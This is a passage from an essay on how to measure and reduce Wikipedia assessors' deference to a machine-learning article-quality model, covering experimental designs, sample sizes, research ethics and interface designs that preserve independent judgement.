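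The child protection trial also shows that advice can change decisions without replacing judgement. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Similarly, an assessor surprised by a predicted B might reread the lighthouse article and find a good reason to agree. This would count as deference in the experiment, because the assessor would have recorded a C without the prediction. Researchers would need to compare the assessor's grade with independent grades to tell whether the change was an improvement.

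Hiding predictions at random can make their effect look smaller than it is, because an assessor who repeatedly sees the model give a B to articles with thirty footnotes may start doing the same when the prediction is hidden. Researchers could avoid this by hiding all predictions from some editors and none from others, but they would need more editors.

### A worked experiment

Suppose assessors' grades match the model's prediction 60 per cent of the time when it is hidden and 72 per cent when it is shown. Of every 100 articles, 60 would have matched anyway. The prediction changed the outcome for 12 of the other 40, so the rate of deference is:

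d = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30

This is the agreement formula for accepted predictions, solved for d. For the Dane County trial, it gives 0.056 / 0.301, or about 0.19.

The 0.30 is a net figure. If some assessors react against the model, 14 grades might move towards its predictions and two away from them, which would also raise the match rate by 12 points. An assessor who accepts a prediction without reading the article doesn't affect d if they would have chosen the same class anyway.

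The number of grades needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. To find a rise in the match rate from 60 to 65 per cent, which corresponds to a d of 0.125, they would need about 1,470 grades in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Here 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. At three minutes an article, assessors would need about 147 hours to grade both groups. Detecting a rise from 60 to 72 per cent would take only about 240 grades per group.

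With 1,470 grades per group, an estimated d of 0.30 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.37. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish moderate deference from almost none, but not to compare deference across all six predicted classes. Researchers who mainly care about the boundary between C and B should choose articles near it, instead of having volunteers grade mostly stubs.

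The calculation treats every grade as independent. If each editor grades 50 articles and sees either all of the predictions or none, the grades of one generous editor will tend to be wrong in the same direction. Even a small correlation of 0.02 between an editor's grades would nearly double the required sample:

1,470 × (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 2,900

That is about 58 editors per group. Hiding predictions at random within each editor's set of articles avoids most of this cost.

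A third group could see the predicted class already filled in. The difference between the hidden and shown groups would measure the effect of seeing a prediction, and the difference between the shown and prefilled groups would measure what prefilling adds. If the match rates were 60 per cent in the hidden group, 72 in the shown group and 75 in the prefilled group, seeing the prediction would have raised the rate by 12 percentage points and prefilling by another 3.

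### Asking first and planting errors

In the two-step design, assessors grade an article before seeing the prediction and can then revise their grade. Because they have to think about the article first, the design works well for studying deference after reading but poorly for studying how often people accept a prediction without examining the article. People may also stick to their first grade to avoid looking inconsistent.

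It is unclear how much it matters whether people are asked for their own judgment before they see a prediction. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw an AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but equally accurate groups could still rely on the AI to different degrees.

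People sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, so the experiment also needs a group that grades each article twice without seeing a prediction. If 10 per cent of that group's grades move to the class the model predicted, only switches above that rate among people who see the prediction are evidence of its influence.

Researchers can plant errors to test directly for the most worrying case, in which an assessor accepts a wrong prediction. For example, they could show a prediction of B for an article that the panel agrees is a C, then count how many assessors record a B. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's wrong advice in 40 per cent of cases when it came without an explanation and 38 per cent when it came with one. The remaining 60 per cent or so isn't all deference, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer unaided. An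 experiment with assessors would therefore need a comparison group that grades the same articles without seeing the prediction.

Researchers can measure deference using a model's real errors. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right about 86 per cent of the time, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. A similar test on Wikipedia could use articles that the quality model overrates, which would be more realistic than attaching a "Featured Article" label to a stub. However, assessors who saw that many mistakes might become more suspicious of the model than usual.

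### Learning from grades already on record

Blind regrading could reveal past deference. New assessors would grade the same version of each article that the original assessor graded, without seeing the recorded grade or the model's prediction. Researchers would then select the articles that the new assessors graded C and the model predicted would be B. If, for example, the recorded grade is B for 70 per cent of those originally graded with Rater and 50 per cent of those originally graded without it, Rater's users may have deferred to the prediction.

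The assessors may also just be generous. Researchers can check this by looking at articles for which the model predicts a lower class than blind assessors choose. Deferential assessors would grade these articles too low, while generous ones would not. At least two people should regrade each article without seeing the prediction, so that researchers know how often blind assessors disagree.

Deference could be measured without judging which grade is right by comparing articles for which the model's top two grades are nearly tied. Suppose the model gives one article a 36 per cent chance of being a B and a 35 per cent chance of being a C, and gives a similar article the reverse. The first is labelled B and the second C, although their predicted probabilities are almost the same. If assessors who see the labels record noticeably more Bs when B is narrowly ahead than when C is, the label must be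 influencing them. Researchers have already used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study Wikipedia's damage flags.

The other four probabilities should be similar too. TeBlunthuis gives an example of two articles that the model labels C with a probability of 40 per cent. One is equally likely to be a Stub or a Start, and the other is equally likely to be a B or a Good Article. An assessor would probably treat them very differently.

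Researchers can check the method on grades from before 2015, when assessors couldn't have seen an ORES prediction. If the number of Bs jumps at the tie in those years, something other than deference is causing it. The estimate would apply mainly to articles whose grade is in doubt, and assessors who notice that the predicted label has a probability of 36 per cent may not take it very seriously.

A model update changes the label while the text stays the same. Researchers would run the old and new models on the version of each article that an assessor graded. For some articles both models would predict C, and for others the old one would predict C and the new one B. Suppose the share of Bs that assessors record for the articles whose label changed is 30 per cent before the update and 42 per cent after it, while for the articles with an unchanged label it goes from 30 to 34 per cent. The estimated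 effect is then:

(42 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 8 percentage points

Researchers must run both models on the same text, because an article's stored prediction may have changed after somebody expanded the article. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes the article-quality code and model files, which makes this possible in principle. But developers no longer retrain the model, so researchers would have to use past updates and find out exactly when each one reached the tools.

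The same subtraction works for editors who adopt Rater. If their match rate rises from 58 to 70 per cent while that of editors who haven't adopted it goes from 58 to 62, the difference is again 8 points. I would be cautious with this design, though, because

 people often install a tool when they are about to do more of a job. An editor who starts working through a backlog of short articles would match the model more often even with predictions switched off. Comparing only articles of similar length and predicted class would reduce the problem, but not remove it.

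### Signs that nobody read the article

Time and scrolling data can reveal some cases that match rates miss, where editors accept a predicted grade without checking the article. With volunteers' permission, a script could record how long they had the article open, how far down they scrolled and when they saved the grade.

Public page histories record when editors saved their changes, but not when they read the article. An editor who saves grades for twenty long articles at ten-second intervals didn't read them between saves, but may have read them earlier in separate browser tabs. Fast grading is also weak evidence of deference when the articles are stubs, because an experienced assessor can recognise a stub at a glance.

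A more informative measure would be how grading time varies with an article's length. It should rise with length if assessors read the articles, and stay at about a few seconds if they just accept the predicted label. Randomly hiding the prediction as well would be better still. If assessors typically spend 90 seconds on an article with the prediction hidden and 30 seconds with it shown, the prediction is probably replacing some of their reading.

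A lack of scrolling is easier to interpret than scrolling. An assessor who never gets past the lighthouse article's introduction can't have noticed that its history stops in 1910, but one who scrolls to the end may still have missed it. Schroeder's labelling experiment suggests that a long visit doesn't rule out deference either.

### Showing an increase over the years

A single experiment can't show whether editors are deferring more over time. Researchers would have to repeat it and compare d from one year to the next. Ideally, they would recruit editors of similar experience each time and reuse the same saved versions of the articles and the same predictions, so that changes in the model or in the mix of articles couldn't explain a rise in d.

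Detecting a change in deference between two years takes many more grades. Suppose the match rate with predictions hidden is 60 per cent in both years, while the rate with predictions shown rises from 72 to 77 per cent. The rate of deference would then have risen from 0.30 to 0.425. To detect this increase with 80 per cent power, researchers would need about 2,700 grades in each of four groups, or nearly 11,000 altogether.

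Retesting some of the same editors would show whether individuals change as they get used to the model, and recruiting new participants for each round would show whether the community as a whole has changed. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance at each interaction and seldom look at how it develops, so research elsewhere offers little guidance on what to expect.

Experiments can't measure deference in past years, but blind regrading and near-ties can be applied to old grades year by year. If the jump at near-ties were zero in 2014, four percentage points in 2018 and nine in 2025, predictions would have gained influence over recorded grades. To show that assessors who saw predictions had also become more deferential, researchers would need to know how many assessors saw one each year.

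The model was trained on some of the old grades, so researchers should leave those articles out. Including them would overstate how closely the model's predictions match early assessors' grades. People who regrade old versions should use the criteria of the time, because today's assessors expect more references.

### What the public records contain

Talk-page histories show who recorded each quality class and when, and the Wikimedia Foundation releases database snapshots for analysis. TeBlunthuis used such a snapshot, but some of the graded article versions had since been deleted. An article and its talk page have separate histories, so researchers have to match them by date.

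Recalculating a prediction doesn't prove that an assessor saw it. Another version of the model may have been running at the time, and stored scores aren't always available. For the damage model, Levonian and colleagues could get historical predictions only up to the end of 2019.

The histories of Rater's preference pages show when some editors turned prefilling on, and an edit summary may name the tool an editor used to save a grade. But the public record doesn't show whether a prediction was on the screen, whether the editor looked at it or how much of the article they read. Wikimedia could help researchers by recording, with each saved grade, which prediction the tool displayed.

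### Getting the community's consent

Studies of public snapshots take none of the volunteers' time, but they can embarrass editors. A table of named editors and their estimated rates of deference could look like a list of careless assessors, and the estimates for individuals would be very uncertain. Publishing only totals for large groups would avoid this.

Experiments need more preparation. *Ethically researching Wikipedia*, a Wikipedia information page, says that researchers should follow their profession's ethical codes, design studies that do no harm and get any permission they need. Wikipedia's essay on research recruitment advises them to describe the project and their recruitment plan, then obtain consensus from the community before sending mass messages. According to the essay, researchers want more participants than the community can supply, and they should be considerate of volunteers'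 time. Neither page is a formal policy, but a team that ignored them would probably find few willing assessors.

Researchers also need each participant's consent, even if the community has approved the study. Editors should know that a script will hide some predictions or record their scrolling, and should be able to leave the study. This is harder for researchers who plant errors, because a full explanation in advance would make participants unusually wary of the predictions. They could tell participants that some predictions may be wrong, which is also true of the real model, and explain the details afterwards. They should store the grades in a separate database so that no mistaken grade ends up on a real talk page.

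Editors who agree to let researchers watch them grade articles are probably more careful than average, and will be even more careful while they are taking part. An experiment with volunteers may therefore underestimate deference during ordinary work, such as clearing a backlog. Comparing the volunteers' earlier public grades with those of other assessors would give some idea of how different the volunteers are.

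## When accepting a prediction is justified, and designs that protect independent judgement

Accepting a prediction improves the recorded grades if the model is right more often than the assessor on the articles where they disagree. Nobody seems to have tested this on Wikipedia's assessors. Given the model's known errors, it is more plausible for very short articles than for an article like the lighthouse one, which could be a C or a B.

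### The case for accepting predictions

Das and colleagues call it "largely impossible" for editors to keep the grades complete and current, and a rough calculation supports them. At three minutes each, the 316,428 ungraded pages would take nearly 16,000 hours to grade, and the 8.4 million graded ones would take about 420,000 hours to reread. Stubs need less time, but the total would still be far more than volunteers can spare. Smith and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's content and readership keep growing while its communities of active editors do not. The people they interviewed agreed that tools built on ORES should reduce the work.

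Grades also go out of date, so a rough prediction from an article's current text may describe it better than a careful grade from years ago. In a comment on Ross (2010), *Experiments with article assessment*, the editor John Broughton argued that an article with more than 1,000 words and five footnotes can't possibly be a stub. He wanted a computer to discard the old grade once the article had clearly outgrown it, but not to assign the new one.

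Without machine grades, much of the backlog would have no grades. A WikiProject that wants to expand its weakest articles can do more with a list of probable stubs than with a list of ungraded articles, even if one in six entries is wrong.

These are strong arguments for calculating predictions and showing them to people, but weaker ones for saving a prediction under an editor's name, since anyone can get a fresh prediction from Lift Wing. Accepting a prediction as a grade is justified only if it is better than the grade the assessor would otherwise have recorded.

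### How much human graders disagree

When two careful editors would often choose different classes, an assessor loses less by accepting the model's choice. Shen, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Uncertainty in Collaborative Document Quality Assessment*, give the example of Warden Head Light, an article that WikiProject Lighthouses once graded B and WikiProject Australia graded Start. They collected 29,097 articles, roughly balanced between the six classes, and found conflicting grades on about 7 per cent. The rates below come from their counts.

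| Article's main grade | Articles | With conflicting project grades |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | 4,931 | 2.1% |
| Start | 4,924 | 5.6% |
| C | 4,523 | 16.0% |
| B | 4,843 | 18.4% |
| Good Article | 4,878 | 0.6% |
| Featured Article | 4,998 | 0.7% |

Most of the conflict between grades is over Bs and Cs, where the model is also weakest. Shen, Salehi and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Approach to Assessing Document Quality*, looked only at articles with at least three grades and found conflicts in more than 20 per cent of the Bs and Cs, compared with 0.7 per cent of Good and Featured Articles. This conflict rate doesn't mean that each grader is unreliable, because three graders have more chances to disagree than two. If each of three projects independently had a 7 per cent chance of departing from the usual grade, all three would give that grade about 80 per cent of the time (0.93³ ≈ 0.80).

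These figures are a poor measure of how often two people reading the same text would agree. An article that only one project has graded can't show a conflict, and projects often copy each other, so the true rate of disagreement could be much higher. Copying probably explains the near-perfect agreement at the top of the scale. *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (2018) reports that when Mewtwo, an article about a Pokémon character, became a Good Article in October 2009, both of its WikiProjects soon changed their grades from B to match. Projects may also differ because of different standards or because one is slower to update its grades, as the same study warns, and neither kind of conflict is evidence of poor judgement.

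A better test would have several people grade the same version of an article without seeing each other's answers. In 2010 Amy Roth, a research analyst at the Wikimedia Foundation, planned one for articles on American public policy. Wikipedians and outside experts would rate a random sample, then rate it again later. Roth expected to learn most about the Start, C and B grades. Ross reported that recruitment had "gone poorly", and it isn't clear what the test found.

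Disagreement between editors doesn't show that the model would do better. In Shen and Beck's tests, a random forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the main grade for articles with consistent grades, but only 0.53 for articles with conflicting grades. Part of that drop occurred because about four-fifths of the conflicting articles were Bs or Cs, and correlations shrink when the grades are so close together. The typical error, which this affects less, was about 17 per cent larger for the conflicting articles. The model is therefore somewhat less accurate on the articles where an undecided assessor would most like help.

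### The test for justified acceptance

When the assessor and the model would choose the same class, accepting the prediction can save time but can't change the grade. Only the disputed articles matter:

gain from always accepting = disputed articles the model gets right − disputed articles the assessor gets right

In a hypothetical example, an assessor and the model disagree on 100 articles, and a panel of experienced editors grades them without seeing either answer. The panel's grade matches the assessor's on 55 articles, the model's on 30 and neither on 15. The assessor would get 25 fewer grades right by always accepting the prediction.

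The model's overall accuracy isn't enough to decide whether an assessor should defer to it. If the 100 disputes came from 250 articles, and the panel confirmed 140 of the 150 grades on which the assessor and the model agreed, the model would be right on 170 articles, or 68 per cent, which is better than its published results on balanced samples. But the assessor would be right on 195, or 78 per cent, and so should still not defer to the model on every article.

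A blanket rule may also be the wrong one. Here are the same 100 invented disputes, divided by predicted class:

| Predicted class | Disputes | Assessor right | Model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub or Start | 30 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| C or B | 70 | 45 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 30 | 15 |

An assessor who accepted only the Stub and Start predictions would get 17 + 45 = 62 grades right, seven more than by accepting none. The result also depends on the assessor's knowledge of the subject. A maritime historian who disagrees with a prediction might usually be right if the article is about lighthouses but usually wrong if it is about algebra.

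Real data give some reason to expect a split like this. *A Multimodal Approach to Assessing Document Quality* includes a full table of errors for a model that reads an article's text and also analyses a screenshot of the page. It is a research model, not the one in Rater, and matched 59.4 per cent of grades in a balanced test. Applying its error rates to the number of articles that held each grade at the time gives these estimates:

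| Model's label | Share of articles that hold this grade | Most common other grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | 84% | Start (16%) |
| Start | 69% | Stub (24%) |
| C | 20% | Start (68%) |
| B | 20% | C (37%) |

Accepting a Stub prediction without much thought is unlikely to do harm, because it is usually right and most of its errors are off by one class. A prediction of B deserves far more suspicion, since it is wrong about four times in five. These figures come from comparing predictions with recorded grades, so they show where the model errs but not how often it would be more accurate than a particular assessor.

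An assessor also has an advantage in the middle of the scale, because the model can't judge how factually complete an article is. The classes mainly reflect this completeness, according to Wikipedia's content assessment guideline.

The real test would be affordable. At the rate Ross offers WikiAnnotate's editors, assessing 1,000 disputed articles three times each would cost $12,600 and take 300 to 600 hours. The panel would have to grade the version of each article that the assessor saw.

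### When some mistakes cost more than others

Counting right and wrong grades gives every mistake the same weight. Shen, Beck and colleagues considered a system that sends apparently excellent articles to expert reviewers. Wrongly predicting that an article is a "Featured Article" wastes the reviewers' time, so the researchers gave false predictions of the top two classes a penalty up to ten times that of other errors. The system then picks the class with the lowest expected penalty, which may not be the most probable class.

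The same reasoning applies to a single editor choosing between B and C. An overrated article drops off the lists of work to do, while an underrated one may get attention it doesn't need. Say overrating costs two points per class and underrating costs one, and the lighthouse article has a 50 per cent chance of being a B, 40 per cent of being a C and 10 per cent of being a Start:

expected cost of recording B = 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.2

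expected cost of recording C = 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

C is the better choice even though B is more likely to be right. An assessor who accepts the predicted class is in effect treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

Mistakes matter more when everyone makes the same ones. If two assessors are each wrong on 20 of 100 articles, and they make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong on only about four, so a second reading will catch most errors. If both accept predictions that are wrong on 20 articles, they will make the same 20 mistakes. Relying on a model that is slightly more accurate than the average editor could therefore still leave Wikipedia with mistakes that are harder to find.

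Editors' mistakes aren't fully independent of a model's. According to Wikipedia's essay on assessing articles, editors commonly grade short articles as Stub or Start even when there is nothing more to say about the subject, and long ones as B or higher even when a lot is missing. A model that relies heavily on length is likely to make the same error. On such articles, an editor's agreement with the model adds little assurance that the grade is right, even if the editor never saw the prediction.

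### Designs that keep the assessor's judgement

Tool makers can change when a prediction appears, what comes with it and how the talk page records it.

| Design | What the assessor of the lighthouse article would see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | An empty form, then the predicted B after choosing a class | Slower, and less popular with users |
| Show all probabilities | B 50%, C 40%, Start 10% | More to read, and the percentages need correcting |
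| Give reasons | B, with the features behind it | Can make a wrong prediction more persuasive |
| Withhold uncertain predictions | No prediction | Less help with the hard cases |
| Label machine grades | B, marked "unreviewed" until somebody checks it | Creates a second backlog |

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them a prediction has the best experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system offered advice, some of it wrong. Depending on the version, people had to decide before they saw the advice, click to see it, or wait for it to appear. The researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing.

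People followed wrong advice less often with designs that made them stop and think than with two simpler designs that only explained the advice. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort.

Both drawbacks would matter on Wikipedia. Unlike a company's staff, who can be required to use an annoying form, volunteers can uninstall Rater. The design may also be least helpful to assessors who skim articles, since they can choose any class just to see the prediction. Asking first doesn't always improve the final answers, and it made no clear difference to accuracy in the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

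Wikipedia's 2010 public policy project asked assessors for more thought by having them score comprehensiveness, sourcing, neutrality, readability, formatting and illustrations separately. A formula then turned the scores into the usual classes. To score comprehensiveness, an assessor would have to think about what the lighthouse article leaves out. Ross hoped the scheme would make grades more consistent, but admitted that it was more complicated and hadn't attracted enough active reviewers. In the comments, one editor argued that an experienced person can tell a Start from a C or a B at a glance, and that people spending so much time on assessment should be writing articles instead.

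### Probabilities and reasons

Tools can easily show the probability of every grade, because the model already produces all six. An assessor who sees B at 50 per cent and C at 40 per cent at least knows that the prediction is doubtful. Tool makers should first adjust the probabilities for the actual share of articles in each grade, or the display will make high grades look more likely than they are.

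Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. People also need to know something the model doesn't. If so, probabilities would help the maritime historian more than the person clearing a backlog, who could see that a prediction is doubtful without having a better answer. Shen, Beck and colleagues planned future work on how Wikipedians respond to information about uncertainty.

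Explanations have a mixed record of helping people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, one of the 2026 experiments described earlier, they barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

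In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for the mixed results. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. People seem to weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

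By that standard, the article-quality model provides few good reasons for its predictions. An assessor can easily confirm that the lighthouse article has six sections and thirty footnotes, but that doesn't test whether the article is a B. Checking those two facts might even make the assessor more confident, though neither has anything to do with the seventy years the article leaves out. A warning about a particular unsourced paragraph would be more useful.

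Small details of the form can also push people towards accepting a prediction. In Beck and colleagues' 2025 emissions experiment, people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to type in a replacement for each one they rejected. A form that asked assessors to justify only the grades that differ from the prediction would probably have the same effect. If Rater asks for a reason, it should ask every assessor, whether or not their grade matches the prediction. Suggestions for improving the article would be a useful reason to give, and they are hard to write without reading the text. One commenter on the 2010 scheme already left such suggestions on the talk page when grading an article.

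### Withholding predictions and labelling grades

The estimates for the research model suggest that a tool's predictions would match the recorded grade more often if it hid its least reliable labels. If the tool showed every label, about 65 per cent of its predictions would match. If it showed only Stub and Start, about 78 per cent would match, but only about 78 per cent of articles would get a prediction.

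A tool could instead withhold a prediction when the model's uncertainty is high, but models differ in how well they estimate that uncertainty. Shen, Beck and colleagues compared a random forest with a Gaussian process, which gives a range of likely scores for each article. They scored both with a penalty that is highest for confident mistakes. The random forest had a lower penalty than the Gaussian process on articles with consistent grades (0.98 against 1.22), but a higher one on articles with conflicting grades (1.64 against 1.36). The more cautious Gaussian process would therefore be a better choice for deciding when to withhold a prediction, though it would also hide more correct ones.

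Withholding some predictions could also make assessors more complacent, because the ones they still see would usually be right. That tradeoff is reasonable for stubs, but complacency would become dangerous if the model became less accurate, because assessors would be slow to notice.

Labelling a machine grade as unreviewed, as AutoAssessBot would have done, probably wouldn't make assessors more independent. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who knew that suggestions came from AI still chose most of them. The label would at least separate machine grades from human ones, but somebody would still have to review them. If nobody did, Wikipedia would have many unreviewed machine grades, but labelling them as such would still be better than recording them under editors' names.

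A tool could also combine these designs by showing Stub and Start predictions immediately and asking for the assessor's own grade first when the model predicts C or B. The research model rates about a fifth of articles C or B, so someone grading fifty articles would see about ten of them. At three minutes each, reading those ten would take half an hour, compared with two and a half hours for all fifty.

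Nobody seems to have tried this on Wikipedia. Assessors would soon learn that an empty space means C or B, so hiding the prediction would still reveal most of it. The tool could make the empty space less informative by also hiding a random selection of Stub and Start predictions. This would take assessors a little more time, but it would also provide grades made without a visible prediction, which researchers need to measure deference.
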